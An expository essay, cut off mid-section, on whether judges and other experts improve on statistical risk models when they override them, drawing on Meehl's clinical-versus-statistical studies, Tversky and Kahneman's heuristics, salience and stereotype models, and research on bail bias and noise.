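# Human judgement error as the standard for judging decisions made with risk models

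## Risk models, the experts who override them, and the question this raises

A risk model is a formula or trained program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate the probability of a bad outcome. This estimate is called a risk score. Courts use risk models to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime, child-welfare agencies use them to screen reports of neglect and abuse, and researchers have built them for emergency medicine. A person usually makes the final decision, and a decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override.

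A bail judge, for example, decides whether someone under arrest goes home or to jail while the case is pending. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a sample of the report that bail judges read in one large mid-Atlantic city. The report gives the defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The defendant in the sample has a 5 and a 4, and the recommendation is release, on condition that the defendant checks in with a pretrial officer in person. The report lists below the scores the facts used to calculate them, such as age at first arrest and number of prior arrests, and some facts that were not used, such as where the defendant lives. By law the judge may consider only what bears on those two risks.

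Suppose the judge reads this report and sets a money bail that the defendant cannot pay. We can't tell from this case alone whether that was a mistake, because if the defendant sits in jail, nobody learns what he would have done outside. Researchers call the general problem "selective labels", because outcomes are visible only for cases treated one way. A new arrest would not prove a release wrong either, since one in five defendants with a 20% risk will get into trouble even when the estimate is perfect. A judge's overrides can only be good or bad as a set, over many defendants and against some standard.

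The standard has to cover two errors. A false alarm is detaining someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, and a missed danger is releasing someone who then fails to return or gets into trouble. No cutoff on a risk score avoids both, because lowering it to detain more dangerous people also means detaining more harmless ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat the choice of cutoff as normative rather than empirical in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on risk models in criminal justice.

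Angelova and colleagues distinguish two reasons a judge can have for overriding a risk model. She may accept the model's ranking of defendants from safest to most dangerous but want to release fewer of them than the tool's designers did. Or she may think the ranking is wrong, and that this defendant is more dangerous than others with the same scores. Only a judge who disagrees with the ranking has made a prediction that can turn out better or worse than the model's. To test that prediction, one compares how often the people she released got into trouble with how often the same number of people picked by the model would have.

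### The argument from human error

The usual case for following the model starts from psychology. Angelova and colleagues open their paper with it. Human decisions, they write, are often mistaken, noisy and biased, and they cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described the mental shortcuts behind many predictable errors; the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, who modelled how striking features draw more weight than they deserve; and a 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on how widely experts differ over the same case. Bias here means error that leans the same way on average across cases. Noise means unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, between experts or within one expert over time. These failings helped to spread risk models, and a person with the power to override may bring them back in. Angelova and colleagues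 leave open whether that happens. Someone who takes the reasoning all the way to a verdict on reluctant experts needs four steps:

1. Experts' judgements are biased and noisy.
2. A risk model's estimates are less so.
3. An expert who overrides the model puts the bias and noise back into the decision.
4. Reluctance to follow the model is therefore a defect, which training or rules should remove.

Any of these can fail, and they fail in different ways.

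Much evidence shows that experts are biased and noisy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments with written cases in which professional judges showed anchoring (an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards itself), hindsight bias and neglect of base rates, among other errors. They also warn that this research does not directly estimate how wrong judges' predictions are. A bias that appears in a written exercise may be small in a courtroom, and simple shortcuts sometimes predict surprisingly well. Some of the variation between judges may not be error, because a strict judge and a lenient one can see the same risk but weigh false positives and false negatives differently.

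The model has no noise in the narrow sense, since the same recorded facts always produce the same score. But it can still be biased, erring in the same direction about every defendant of a certain kind. The records can also be a poor stand-in for what a court cares about. Most studies that test these tools count new arrests or convictions, but many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do depends partly on where the police put their resources. Whether a tool errs less than the experts who use it needs to be measured separately for each tool.

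The weakest part of the argument seems to be the step from how well experts predict in general to how well they predict when they override the model, because experts do not override at random. A judge might predict worse than the model across all defendants but better in the few cases where she overrides it, because she knows something relevant about those defendants. She might equally do worse in those cases if she is reacting to a lurid charge or a bad mood. Her average error across all defendants is therefore not enough to determine whether her overrides improve on the model's predictions.

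Even if overrides make predictions worse on average, there may be some experts who should keep overriding the model. In sentencing, unlike bail, the law lets judges weigh punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a judge may depart from the model for reasons unrelated to prediction. A doctor or judge who has never seen the model's track record also could not have known what a researcher learns by adding up the errors later. This difference matters for the experiments on algorithm aversion, the choice of human judgement over an algorithm that performs better.

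### Where an override comes from

A little notation helps to keep these possibilities apart. Let Y be the outcome, equal to 1 if the bad event happens and 0 if it does not. Let X stand for the recorded facts that go into the model. V is private information: facts the person can see and the risk model cannot, whether or not they predict the outcome. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for irrelevant cues, such as the judge's fatigue. Then

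- the risk model's estimate is f(X);
- the expert's own estimate is g(X, V, ε);
- the estimate of an expert who has read the score is g(X, V, ε, f(X)).

The letters f and g stand for two ways of combining information into a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set the problem up in much the same way, but write U instead of V. Angelova and colleagues instead count some irrelevant cues, such as whether the local football team won that week, as private information that happens not to predict anything. The distinction between private information and irrelevant cues is blurred in any case, since a defendant's demeanour, for example, may or may not be a useful sign.

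An expert and a model can disagree for three reasons. She may weigh X differently, for example by treating probation status as a stronger warning than the formula does. This is not necessarily an error, because many pretrial formulas are deliberately simple and only roughly capture what could be predicted from the recorded facts. She may use V, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, which can make her judgement more or less accurate depending on whether the fact is predictive and whether she gives it the right weight. Or ε may have affected her judgement, which on average can only make it less accurate. The model avoids ε because it uses only X, but for the same reason it cannot use V. Defenders of expert discretion tend to focus on V and critics on ε, but the court record shows only that the judge departed from the recommendation.

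### Three comparisons that are easy to run together

Much confusion about risk models comes from using an answer to one question as if it answered another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three comparisons:

- Model against outcome: how close does f(X) come to Y?
- Model against expert: does f(X) come closer to Y than g(X, V, ε) does?
- Expert with model against either alone: are the decisions of an expert who has read the score better than her unaided decisions, and better than the ones the model would have produced with nobody to override it?

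Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can be a misleading measure of a risk model. If fewer than 5% of defendants commit a new crime, a model that predicts no crime for anybody is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to commit a new crime than to a randomly chosen defendant who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A review of six American pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The tools therefore carry information, but they put roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. These values don't show whether the tools are better or worse than judges, because they don't measure how judges would have ranked the same people.

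Even if a model predicts better than the experts, its advice may do little good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but still clearly worse than the algorithm. One could cite the improvement to defend human oversight, or the remaining gap to argue for abolishing it. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction after seeing the advice in only 7% of cases, so even very accurate advice could not have changed many decisions.

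The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model that predicts worse than experts on its own could still improve their decisions if it is right in cases where they tend to be wrong and they can recognise those cases.

Most of the evidence for the argument from human error concerns experts working without a risk score. It supports the claim that models err less than experts, but it bears only indirectly on overrides, because an expert who has read the score and decides against it is making a different judgement from one who never saw it.

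### Meehl and the contest between experts and formulas

That evidence is also much older than machine learning. In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison between formal prediction and human judgement. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts.

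Hit rates survive for two of the psychiatrists, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces them from the book in which Paul Meehl, of the University of Minnesota, reviewed such studies. When the psychiatrists predicted that a prisoner would succeed on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. Meehl judged that the count had done better, partly because the psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of cases as doubtful. The result is more mixed when the two errors are considered separately. Slightly fewer of the psychiatrists' favourable forecasts were missed dangers, but about half or more of their unfavourable ones were false alarms, and a parole board that relied on those would have kept many people in prison who would have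 done well outside.

Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study was a harder test of private information. Sarbin had a clerk predict the first-term grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota by putting their high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors made predictions with the same two numbers, further test scores, an eight-page form that each student had filled in, and an interview. For women the two methods did about equally well. For men the equation did better. Meehl did not count the difference as significant in 1954, but he and Grove later did. Either way, the extra V gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

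Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) covered 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Later critics found a statistical fault in the exception, which should have counted as a tie. Meehl was more cautious about this result than the book's reputation suggests. In the extracts that Pollock collects, he points out that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. Little was known about the clinicians' skill, and only five studies reported results for each clinician separately, so there was no good way to tell whether some of them could consistently beat the formula.

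In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made the case for formulas to a wider scientific readership in the journal *Science*. William Grove and four colleagues published the fullest count in 2000, in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violation. Grove and Meehl had summarised the results in 1996. In that summary, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were ties. A difference smaller than about 60% correct against 50% counted as a tie. The researchers could find no pattern in the eight studies that favoured experts, and experience made little or no difference.

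The design favoured the experts in one respect, because they always had at least the information that went into the formula, and in most studies they had more. But nearly half the results are ties, which Grove and Meehl credit to the formula because it is cheaper. That is sensible for college admissions. It carries less weight where the harm from a wrong decision far outweighs the expense of an hour of an expert's time. A tie in hit rates also does not mean that the expert and the formula were wrong in the same cases.

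Grove and colleagues left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. That was right for a fair comparison, but it means that the 136 studies they included measure how experts do when they must judge every case. An expert using a risk model can follow it nearly always and override it only where she feels sure.

Practitioners have often replied that they use both methods, so there is nothing to compare. Grove and Meehl reject this argument. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit him and turn him away, so someone has to decide which prediction to follow.

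One of the studies in Meehl's book did look at experts who had seen the formula's prediction. Melton had fourteen counsellors predict the grades of 543 freshmen. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be slightly less accurate than the formula, though the result was only borderline significant. But the weaker counsellors predicted as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table.

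### The broken-leg case

Meehl also supplied the best-known example of an override that is plainly right. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives a certain Professor X a 0.84 probability of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, so nobody would still accept the prediction. Psychologists have since used the term "broken-leg case" for a rare, decisive fact outside the formula that justifies departing from it. Such facts matter even though each is rare because, as Grove and Meehl concede, there may be a great many different ones, and together they could cover a sizeable group of people for whom the formula gives the wrong answer.

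They warn that experts find too many "broken legs", or reasons to override a formula in a particular case. Anyone can see a cast, and everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to walk. But a parole board that overrides a formula because a prisoner seems to have reformed may be wrong about whether he has, and about how much such a change lowers the risk.

They back this up with arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no prediction. Where expert and formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree, and in each of those exactly one of them is right. Let d be the share of cases in which they disagree and q the share of those disagreements in which the expert is right. Then

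expert's accuracy − formula's accuracy = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1).

If experts were right in more than half of their disagreements with the formula (q > ½), they would beat it overall. The studies show that they usually don't. Grove and Meehl therefore conclude that experts tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula. They think experts miss this because experts remember the errors they could have prevented and forget the ones they would have added.

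The arithmetic is sound, but it covers every disagreement, not just the deliberate ones, as Grove and Meehl recognize. Many disagreements, perhaps most, arise because the expert gives the ordinary facts the wrong weights or weights them inconsistently from case to case. Good overrides could be hidden among these disagreements. In an invented example, the expert and the formula disagree in 200 of 1,000 cases, with the expert right in 80 and the formula in 120. The expert is then 4 percentage points less accurate overall. Of those 200 cases, 20 are true broken legs, and the expert gets 18 of them right but only 62 of the other 180. Someone who followed the formula except in those 20 cases would be right in 136 of the 200, more than either the expert or the formula alone. If a supervisor persuaded the expert to ignore broken legs without changing her other habits, she would get 16 more cases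 wrong than before.

The same overall record could therefore support advice to stop overriding altogether or to override rarely and only on clear facts. If research confirmed that the overall record hides some good overrides, Grove and Meehl would have experts accept that the formula generally predicts better and set a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tried to find out. Some evidence has since come from bail courts. In the city whose risk report is described above, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the model when they overrode it, and 10% did better.

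## Predictable errors: Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics and the models of Bordalo and co-authors

A judge who does worse than the model when she overrides it may be reacting to the wrong things, and psychologists have known for half a century what some of those things are likely to be. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people rarely calculate probabilities and instead use heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. They compared this with judging distance by eye. Distant objects look blurred, so people take blur as a sign of distance. This works on most days but makes them overestimate distances in fog. Heuristics are also useful in general, but they cause errors that lean in a predictable direction.

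### Three shortcuts

Representativeness means judging how likely something is to belong to a group by how typical of that group it looks. The best-known test is in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people the same thing, but with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and ambitious father of four who liked home carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

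Nobody knows the right answer for Jack, because nobody knows how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. The design gets around this. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer equal the odds before reading anything (30 to 70, or 70 to 30) multiplied by a number for how strongly the description points to engineers. That number is the same for both groups of readers, so it cancels:

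odds in the second group ÷ odds in the first group = (70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.44.

If the first group put a description at 50%, the second should have put it at about 84%. The averages were 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant, so people did use the base rate (the share of engineers in the whole set), but far too little. With no description, they used it correctly and answered 30% and 70%. But both groups answered 50% when given a description of a man called Dick that the researchers had written to be useless.

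A risk score is much like a base rate, since it gives the frequency of trouble among people with similar records. The experiment therefore suggests how overrides could go wrong. A judge might respect the score until she meets the defendant, then give it little weight even if she has learned nothing useful. She might do this even if she knows the new evidence is weak. In the same paper, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of a student called Tom W., based on personality tests, and ranked the fields he might be studying. Over 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although other people estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students as computer science. Yet the graduate students thought such tests would pick the right field only 23% of the time.

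Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners, who wrote down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

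Tversky and Kahneman's example of a risk judgement is a clinician who wonders whether a patient will attempt suicide. He remembers his suicidal patients best, and nearly all of them were severely depressed, so severe depression looks like a strong warning. He remembers the depressed patients who never made an attempt less well.

Experience can even teach people to see patterns that are not there. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments in which Chapman and Chapman showed lay people the diagnoses of invented mental patients, each with a drawing the patient had supposedly made. The participants later greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when those patients had drawn such eyes less often than others. They thus "rediscovered" much of the unfounded lore that clinicians used to interpret the drawings. A judge who treats an averted gaze as a warning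 sign may have learned to do so in the same way.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. They spun it in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of that percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel land on 10, and 45% among those who saw it land on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

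The article also describes an "illusion of validity", in which people feel sure of a prediction because the facts fit together into a typical picture. But facts often fit together because they repeat one another, and overlapping facts predict less well than the same number of independent ones. An expert's confidence can therefore rise as her information gets worse, which matters for any advice to override a model only when one feels sure.

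### The salience model

Three economists later turned these ideas into formulas that give predictions for new situations. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, dealt with choices between gambles. Their decision maker knows all the probabilities but pays most attention to the outcomes in which the two gambles differ most sharply. Salience is the degree to which a feature stands out and so draws more weight than it deserves. If one gamble pays x and the other pays y in some state of the world, a simple measure of that state's salience is

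σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + c),

where c is a small positive constant. A larger difference is more salient, but the same difference counts for less when both amounts are large. A hundred dollars stands out against nothing and hardly at all against $2,400.

The decision maker ranks the states from most salient (k = 1) to least salient, and replaces each state's true probability p with a decision weight w:

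w(s) = p(s) · δ^k(s) / Σ p(r) · δ^k(r),

where the sum runs over all states r. The number δ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 there is no distortion, and as δ falls towards 0 only the most salient state counts.

A lottery that pays $2,500 with a probability of 33%, $2,400 with 66%, and nothing with 1% is worth $2,409 on average, but most people prefer $2,400 for certain. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, the 1% chance of nothing is by far the most salient state, because getting nothing is so different from getting $2,400. On average that chance costs the gambler 0.01 × 2,400 = $24, while the chance of an extra $100 is worth 0.33 × 100 = $33. But the extra $100 comes second in salience, so the model multiplies its $33 by δ, a factor below 1, and people choose the certain payment whenever 24 > 33δ, or δ is below about 0.73. Under standard theory, removing the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options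 should change nobody's mind, yet most people then switch to the riskier lottery. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to the contrast that is now most salient, $2,500 against nothing.

The paper is about lotteries, but its logic also applies to bail. Released defendants rarely commit violent crimes, but when one does, release turns out far worse than detention would have. In the model, salience distorts the weight of unlikely outcomes most, so a judge who thought this way would detain too many people by her own standards. If the distortion were the same for every defendant, she would still rank them correctly and would only look strict. Her ranking would suffer only when a vivid detail, such as a lurid charge, distinguished one defendant from another with the same risk. Judges' reactions to salient events appear in Angelova and colleagues' bail data.

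### Stereotypes and the kernel of truth

The 2012 model leaves the decision maker's beliefs alone and changes only the weights. In Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, the beliefs themselves are wrong. The same three economists and Katherine Coffman gave representativeness an exact definition. A trait t is representative of a group G if it is more frequent there than in a comparison group, written −G:

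R(t) = p(t | G) / p(t | −G).

People then overestimate the share of representative traits. In one version of the model, the believed share of trait t in G is

p(t | G) · R(t)^θ / Σ p(s | G) · R(s)^θ,

where the sum runs over all traits s, and θ measures how strongly representativeness distorts beliefs. At θ = 0 beliefs are accurate. The authors' example is the belief that people in Florida are old. Only about 17% of them are over 65, and far more are between 19 and 44, but the older group is where Florida differs most from the rest of the country.

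An invented example with θ = 1 shows how this could affect risk estimates. Suppose a judge compares defendants charged with car theft to all other defendants, and each released defendant has one of three outcomes.

| Outcome after release | True share, car theft | True share, others | Ratio R for car theft | Believed share, car theft | Believed share, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 30% | 10% | 3 | 54.7% | 1.6% |
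| No trouble | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 43.8% | 20.3% |
| Missed court date only | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 1.5% | 78.0% |

Twice as many car-theft defendants stay out of trouble as are arrested again. The judge nevertheless believes that a new arrest is the most common outcome, because she focuses on its ratio of 3 and overlooks the ratio of 1.2. The same distortion makes her think that everyone else is almost never arrested, so she raises false alarms about car-theft defendants and misses dangers among the others.

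She is right that car-theft defendants carry more risk of a new arrest. This is the "kernel of truth" result. Suppose that traits can be put in order, like ages or test scores, and that R rises steadily along that order. Then whatever the strength of the distortion,

believed average of G > true average of G > true average of −G > believed average of −G.

A stereotype exaggerates a real difference between groups. In the invented example, a true gap of 20 percentage points in new arrests becomes 53. If two groups are identical, every ratio is 1 and no stereotype forms, so the model does not cover prejudices with no basis in fact. A stereotype also depends on the comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the Irish seem red-haired when compared with other Europeans but Catholic when compared with the Scots.

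The model also offers an explanation for why people neglect base rates. If 5% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of them but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, then about half of those who test positive are ill. People judge the chance of illness to be much higher than half, because illness is far more typical of those who test positive than of those who test negative. Economists have since reported a related error in emergency doctors, who give typical symptoms too much weight.

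To test the theory, the four economists showed 301 people a group of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of participants misremembered the rarer colour as the more common one. When no boy wore green, so that green set the girls apart, 46% did. The result was weaker in other versions. The effect was in the predicted direction in five of six samples when the traits had no natural order, but in only three of five when they had one.

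Surveys of political opinion gave stronger support. Americans overestimated the gap between typical liberals and typical conservatives in 109 of 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales. The evidence on race and gender is less uniform. Bordalo and colleagues cite many studies that found roughly accurate beliefs, and others that found exaggeration or underestimation.

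### Experiments on sitting judges

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave similar problems to 167 federal magistrate judges. They tested for five kinds of error, including anchoring, framing and neglect of base rates, and found a significant effect for each.

To test anchoring, the researchers asked the judges how much they would award a badly injured plaintiff. Some judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous because the injuries were so serious. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, the 66 judges who saw no motion awarded $1.25 million on average, and the 50 who ruled on it awarded $882,000. The researchers put the difference at 29% in a later summary for The Volokh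 Conspiracy, a law blog. There is no correct award to compare these figures with, but the motion should not have affected the awards because it contained no information about the injury.

In the base-rate problem, a barrel fell and injured someone at a warehouse. Workers secured barrels carelessly one time in a thousand. A carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time. The chance that carelessness caused the accident is about 8%, because properly secured barrels are so much more common. Around two in five judges chose the correct range of 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%.

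Framing means that people respond differently to a choice described as a gain than to the same choice described as a loss. Judges rated a settlement differently depending on whether they saw it as money for the plaintiff or a cost to the defendant. They were somewhat less prone than lay people to this error and to the base-rate error, but not to the other three. In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) reported eight more studies of framing with over a thousand judges and again found effects.

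Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, which supports the main finding. In studies with a control group, anchors moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers saw signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise changes the size of the effect.

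### Race and bail in Miami and Philadelphia

Unlike the answers in these experiments, bail decisions can send people to jail. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, a 2017 working paper by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, studied real bail decisions in Miami and Philadelphia. Black defendants there were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to pay for their release. This gap alone does not establish bias, because the two groups might differ in risk.

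The economists used a test that Gary Becker had proposed, which compares marginal defendants, the ones a judge only just decides to release. If a judge applies the same cutoff to everyone, her marginal white and marginal black defendants should have equal risk. If the marginal white defendants get into trouble more often, she has accepted more risk from white defendants than from black defendants. Comparing average rates among everyone released would be misleading, because a group with many very safe members has a low average even under the same cutoff.

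It is hard to tell which defendants are marginal. Cases in the two cities went to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, of whom 9 are arrested again, and a lenient judge releases 70, of whom 11 are. The 10 extra people released are the marginal ones, and 2 of them are arrested again. Arnold and colleagues made a statistical version of this comparison for each race. Release raised the chance of a new arrest by 24.6 percentage points for marginal white defendants and by 4.9 for marginal black defendants. The gap is 19.8 points before rounding, in courts where 17.8% of all defendants were arrested again before their case ended.

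If the estimate is right, the judges ranked defendants' risk incorrectly and were not just strict. They could have reduced new arrests without changing the number of people in jail by releasing some more black defendants and detaining the same number of additional white defendants. The figures count arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the judges' error was larger than it appears.

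The paper attributes this bias against Black defendants to the kind of stereotypes Bordalo and colleagues describe. Black defendants were over-represented among those with the highest predicted risk, especially for violent crime, and a judge who thinks of a group in terms of its most distinctive members would exaggerate the danger of the rest. Hispanic defendants were not significantly over-represented in the highest-risk group, and the researchers found no bias against them. Bias was also greatest among inexperienced part-time judges, who are most likely to fall back on simple rules. Estimated bias was similar for Black and white judges, which is evidence against hostility as the cause, but the margins of error on that comparison were extremely wide.

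These findings fit the stereotype model but don't confirm it, because the researchers observed decisions and arrests, not what judges believed about each group. Their evidence that the judges made errors is much stronger than their evidence about why.

### Gigerenzer's objections

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1980s that this research makes people look worse than they are. Part of his objection is that if probability describes how often something happens in a long series, a question about a single person has no correct answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) accepted some of this in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*. They wrote that, outside random sampling, probability theory does not fix the probability of an event and only limits how probabilities relate to one another. But people break those limits too. Told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a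 concern for social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the combination cannot be more likely than either part alone.

The objection is weak for risk models. A judge sees hundreds of defendants, and if far more or far fewer than 20% of those she considers a 20% risk get into trouble, her estimates are wrong on any understanding of probability.

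Gigerenzer's experimental argument is harder to dismiss. Many people who fail the Linda problem get it right when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested the same change on base-rate problems. For example, if 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and mammograms are positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the other 990, it is easy to see that only 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have the disease. Across 15 such problems, people reached the right answer 16% of the time with percentages and nearly half the time with counts.

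Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had reported the benefit of frequencies themselves, and that frequencies did not eliminate biases. Later evidence supports both sides. In a meta-analysis of such studies, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found that frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, a large improvement that still left about three-quarters of answers wrong. Presentation also matters for risk models. A judge cannot tell from a score of 5 out of 6 how many of 100 such defendants miss a court date, which may explain some of what looks like stubbornness about the score.

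He also argues that simple heuristics can be more accurate than elaborate calculation. To predict which of two cities is larger, for example, a rule called take-the-best uses only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested the rule on 20 real data sets. On cases that had not been used to set up the methods, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. The regression had been fitted too closely to chance patterns in the first cases.

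This is good evidence that ignoring information can help, but weaker support for experts who override a model, because in these tests a computer applied take-the-best and never got tired or changed the order of the clues. A rule applied that way is itself a formula, so the result, if anything, favours short, simple risk models over complicated ones. A judge would get the benefit only if she picked the right clues and used them the same way every time.

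The original effects have mostly held up when other psychologists repeated the experiments, although many other famous results in psychology have not. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues retested 13 findings on 36 groups totalling over 6,000 people. The anchoring effect appeared in all four tests and was larger than in the original study. A framing effect from Tversky and Kahneman's work also replicated, but it was about half as large as in the original.

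### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein had spent years studying fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions quickly and often could not explain how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to find out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy when the environment contains stable clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who forecast political events decades ahead meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

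Bail seems to offer poor conditions for learning from experience. The modest accuracy of the risk models suggests that the clues are weak. Judges get feedback late, if at all, and never for the defendants they jail. Still, they apparently learn something. Arnold and colleagues found less racial bias among experienced judges, and descriptive evidence that these judges predicted misconduct better for all defendants.

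People can draw the wrong lesson even from fast, repeated feedback. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who repeatedly saw a trainee's next landing within minutes of commenting on the last. The instructors noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise and better after harsh criticism, and concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But landings depend partly on luck, so the one after an unusually good or bad landing tends to be closer to the trainee's average, whatever the instructor says.

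### From a laboratory bias to an error rate

Experiments on bias cannot give an expert's error rate, partly because researchers choose problems in which a mental shortcut fails. To test availability, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether letters such as r and k appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words are easier to recall by their first letter, so most people chose the first, but these letters appear more often in third place. The same shortcut gives the right answer for a letter that is more common at the start of words.

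A distorted belief does not always change a decision. The judge in the invented example puts the risk of a new arrest at 55% for car-theft defendants, when it is 30%, and at 2% for others, when it is 10%. If she detains everyone whose risk she puts above 25%, she makes the same decisions she would have made with accurate beliefs. With the same distorted beliefs and a cutoff of 40%, she wrongly detains every car-theft defendant.

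Real defendants also differ within each group, so a stereotype with a kernel of truth can do harm even though it ranks the groups correctly. A car-theft defendant with a steady job and a true risk of 12% may look more dangerous to the judge than another defendant whose true risk is 20%. A risk model that uses employment could correct this error if its weights are sound.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed results in studies that compared the predictions of people and risk models in criminal justice, although models should beat experts almost everywhere if biases led directly to bad predictions. They point out that experiments make the comparison fair by giving people a simpler task than a real judge has, while studies of real decisions have to estimate outcomes that nobody observed. Research on heuristics is still a good guide to which overrides deserve suspicion, such as those that follow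 a vivid story or a group's reputation.

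## Noise: how far experts disagree about the same case

The biases described so far cause most people to err in the same direction. But experts who read the same file also disagree with one another, often widely. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) is about this disagreement, which organisations tend to overlook because it shows only when several people judge the same case.

An organisation can measure noise with a noise audit. It writes up some realistic cases, has many of its experts judge each one independently, and calculates how far apart their answers are. The audit doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it works for decisions like bail, where the right answer is often impossible to find out.

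### Insurance underwriters

The best-known audit took place at a large insurance company, where underwriters decide what premium to charge each client. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes an interview in which Kahneman said the cases were standard for these specialists but expensive, since they involved insuring financial firms against fraud. The company wrote the cases, and about 50 underwriters priced them.

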